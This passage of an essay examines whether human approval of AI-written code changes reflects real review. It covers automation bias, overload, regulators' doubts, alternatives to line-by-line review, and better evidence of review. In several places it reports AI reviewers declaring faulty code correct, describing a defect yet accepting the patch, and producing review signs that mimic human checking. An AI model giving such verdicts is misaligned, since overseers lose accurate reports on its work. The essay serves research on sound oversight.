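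Reviewers can reduce the bias by reaching their own decision before they see the AI's, which has worked in other kinds of AI-assisted decisions. A project could do this by hiding the AI's comments until the reviewer has posted their own. The AI's explanations help when they make its advice easy to check, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance.

Seeing the AI fail can also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the AI had done a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, reviewers could get worse at catching the remaining mistakes as coding agents improve.

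Overload is a separate problem, because a reviewer can distrust AI and still not have time to check its work. Overload may partly explain the approvals at DataFusion that Lamb thinks rest only on an agent's approval. None of the experiments above varied how many changes people had to review, so they can't show how quickly the catch rate falls as that number grows.

### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

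Some financial regulators doubt that checking individual outputs is the right safeguard at all. In May 2026, the news site Risk.net reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, considered it an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the whole process in which they use AI, as firms would have done before. (Another version of the article names Iosco, an international body of securities regulators, in place of the FSB.)

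The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports that participating firms thought AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the consortium, which advises the Bank, expected the idea to become "increasingly strained". These views come from people the Bank consulted and are not Bank policy.

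In June, the FSB consulted on 12 non-binding practices in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the FSB's recommendations on oversight reflect the limits of human review at scale. In October, the FSB still called for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

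These remarks concern AI in finance generally, including systems that may produce thousands of outputs a day. Software changes are usually fewer, and a single one can affect every later transaction, so human review may be more useful for them. But the criticism applies to a company whose engineers approve far more changes than they can read. Its managers could show a complete set of approvals even if nobody was responsible for whether the procedure worked.

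The best defence of recorded approval is that a named approver has a reason to check and can be questioned afterwards. People who expect to answer for a mistake will probably take more care, and several of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said they would check more if the stakes were higher. But these are self-reports, and an incentive won't make reviewers check more if they sincerely believe they have checked enough. Even if the incentive fails and the approver misses a bug, they can often explain why the team wanted the change or which risks it accepted.

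Making an executive responsible for whether reviews find defects doesn't replace making an engineer responsible for each important decision, but a company can do both.

### What the alternatives establish

| Alternative | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger automated tests | The code gives the expected results in the cases tested | Whether those are the right cases |
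| Machine-checked proof | The code meets a precise specification in every case the specification covers | Whether the specification describes what users need |
| AI reviewer | A model examined the change and reported what it found | What it missed, and whether anyone wants the change |
| Review scaled to risk | People spent their time on the changes that somebody ranked as risky | Whether the ranking was right |
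| Sampling | Roughly how often approved changes have problems | The condition of any change outside the sample |

A test with one charge and one equal refund would catch the missing refunds, but the code might still fail with two refunds. A proof that the balance always equals charges minus refunds would rule out both errors. However, if the person who wrote the specification also forgot refunds, the faulty code could still pass with a valid proof. Proofs therefore move a person's work from reading code to reading specifications, which are often shorter but not always easier to read.

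AI reviewers are inexpensive, but in the experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), their detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much specialised knowledge a bug required. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known values. All five AI reviews missed this, raised a concern about sorting instead, and declared the code correct. A panel of four AI tools using models from three families showed the same range. Each experiment included only five functions, so the exact rates mean little, but the results suggest that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, particularly in specialised fields.

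Newer models have a different weakness, which is that they can describe a defect and still accept the patch. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review patches for Django, a web framework, some of which looked plausible but were wrong. The models accepted fewer wrong patches at a higher effort setting. Many of the reviews that accepted a wrong patch had described the defect, much as some human participants had exposed a defect without recognising it. A maintainer who reads the AI's comments and ignores its verdict might catch some of these defects.

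False positives limit how much work AI review saves. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) studied how developers responded to CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, and puts false positives at 35.8%. It also found that CodeRabbit commented on functional defects much more than human reviewers usually do, and that developers accepted many of those comments.

AI and human reviewers may also look for different things. *PROBE* (2026) had coding agents search whole projects for bugs, and the best agent found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. At most 8.1% of any agent's reports matched one of those bugs. Many of the other reports described real bugs, so the 8.1% figure understates the agents' accuracy, but maintainers had given priority to different problems. Searching a whole project is also harder than reviewing one change.

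To test whether human approvals reflect real review, a company could plant 50 known defects in test changes, with its engineers' general agreement, and count how many they caught. If they caught 20, the true catch rate would probably be between 28% and 54%. That range is wide, but most companies have no estimate at all. An open-source project could hardly do the same, because its volunteers already have too much to review.

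### Who lets AI review, and who doesn't

Companies rely on AI reviewers mostly because of the volume of changes. Manji cites Anthropic's report that it merges more than 30,000 changes a day and that its engineers review the intent of a change instead of every line. Spending ten minutes on each change would take more than 5,000 hours a day. The kernel's developers and De Icaza at SwiftTerm use AI reviews only as an aid, and people still make the decision.

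Other projects restrict AI reviews. LLVM requires a person to approve anything an agent posts, including review comments, so contributors don't have to answer feedback that no one has read. SourceHut's ban on AI-written emails should have the same effect, and Godot's maintainers also insist on human approval.

Lamb finds agents' reviews useful, but at DataFusion an agent's approval isn't enough reason to merge a change, because somebody has to judge whether the change makes sense in the system as a whole. Practitioners quoted in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) were most uneasy about AI both writing and reviewing the same code, since an error made in writing could go unnoticed in review.

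### Better signs of review

Both of Manji's engineers said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside it. One ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the automated checks. The other tried boundary values, the largest and smallest inputs a program should accept. Work like this can leave better evidence than an approval does:

- a comment that identifies a particular risk in this change
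- a test that the reviewer added, especially one that fails on the submitted version
- a defect that the author fixed because of the review

An agent can produce all three, so they are evidence that the change was examined, but not that a person examined it. A specific comment can also be irrelevant, as the AI reviewers' concern about sorting was. A careful reviewer of a good change may find no defects and have no reason to add a test. If a company counted defects, that reviewer would seem less diligent than a colleague who complained about variable names.

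Any required sign of review can become a formality. Butler and colleagues made comments optional at first, but some engineers left none even on code with planted bugs, so later participants had to write at least one. This requirement didn't ensure that the comments were useful. Review time would be just as easy to fake, because a reviewer can leave a page open without reading it.

A short note on what the reviewer did and didn't check would avoid penalising people who find nothing. For the billing program, it might read: "I tried a charge with an equal refund. I didn't check currency conversion." A later reader could repeat the test and would know what the reviewer hadn't checked. Manji suggests that teams also define what an approval asserts, and record a person's decision through an account that no agent can use. On GitHub, they could do this by requiring approval from a list of code owners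 that contains only people.

A company could also pick a few approved changes at random each month and ask the approvers to explain them. Reviewers couldn't prepare by filling in a form, but if they had notice, they could ask an agent for a quick summary. Volunteers might reasonably resent such questioning, so it would suit employers better than open-source projects.
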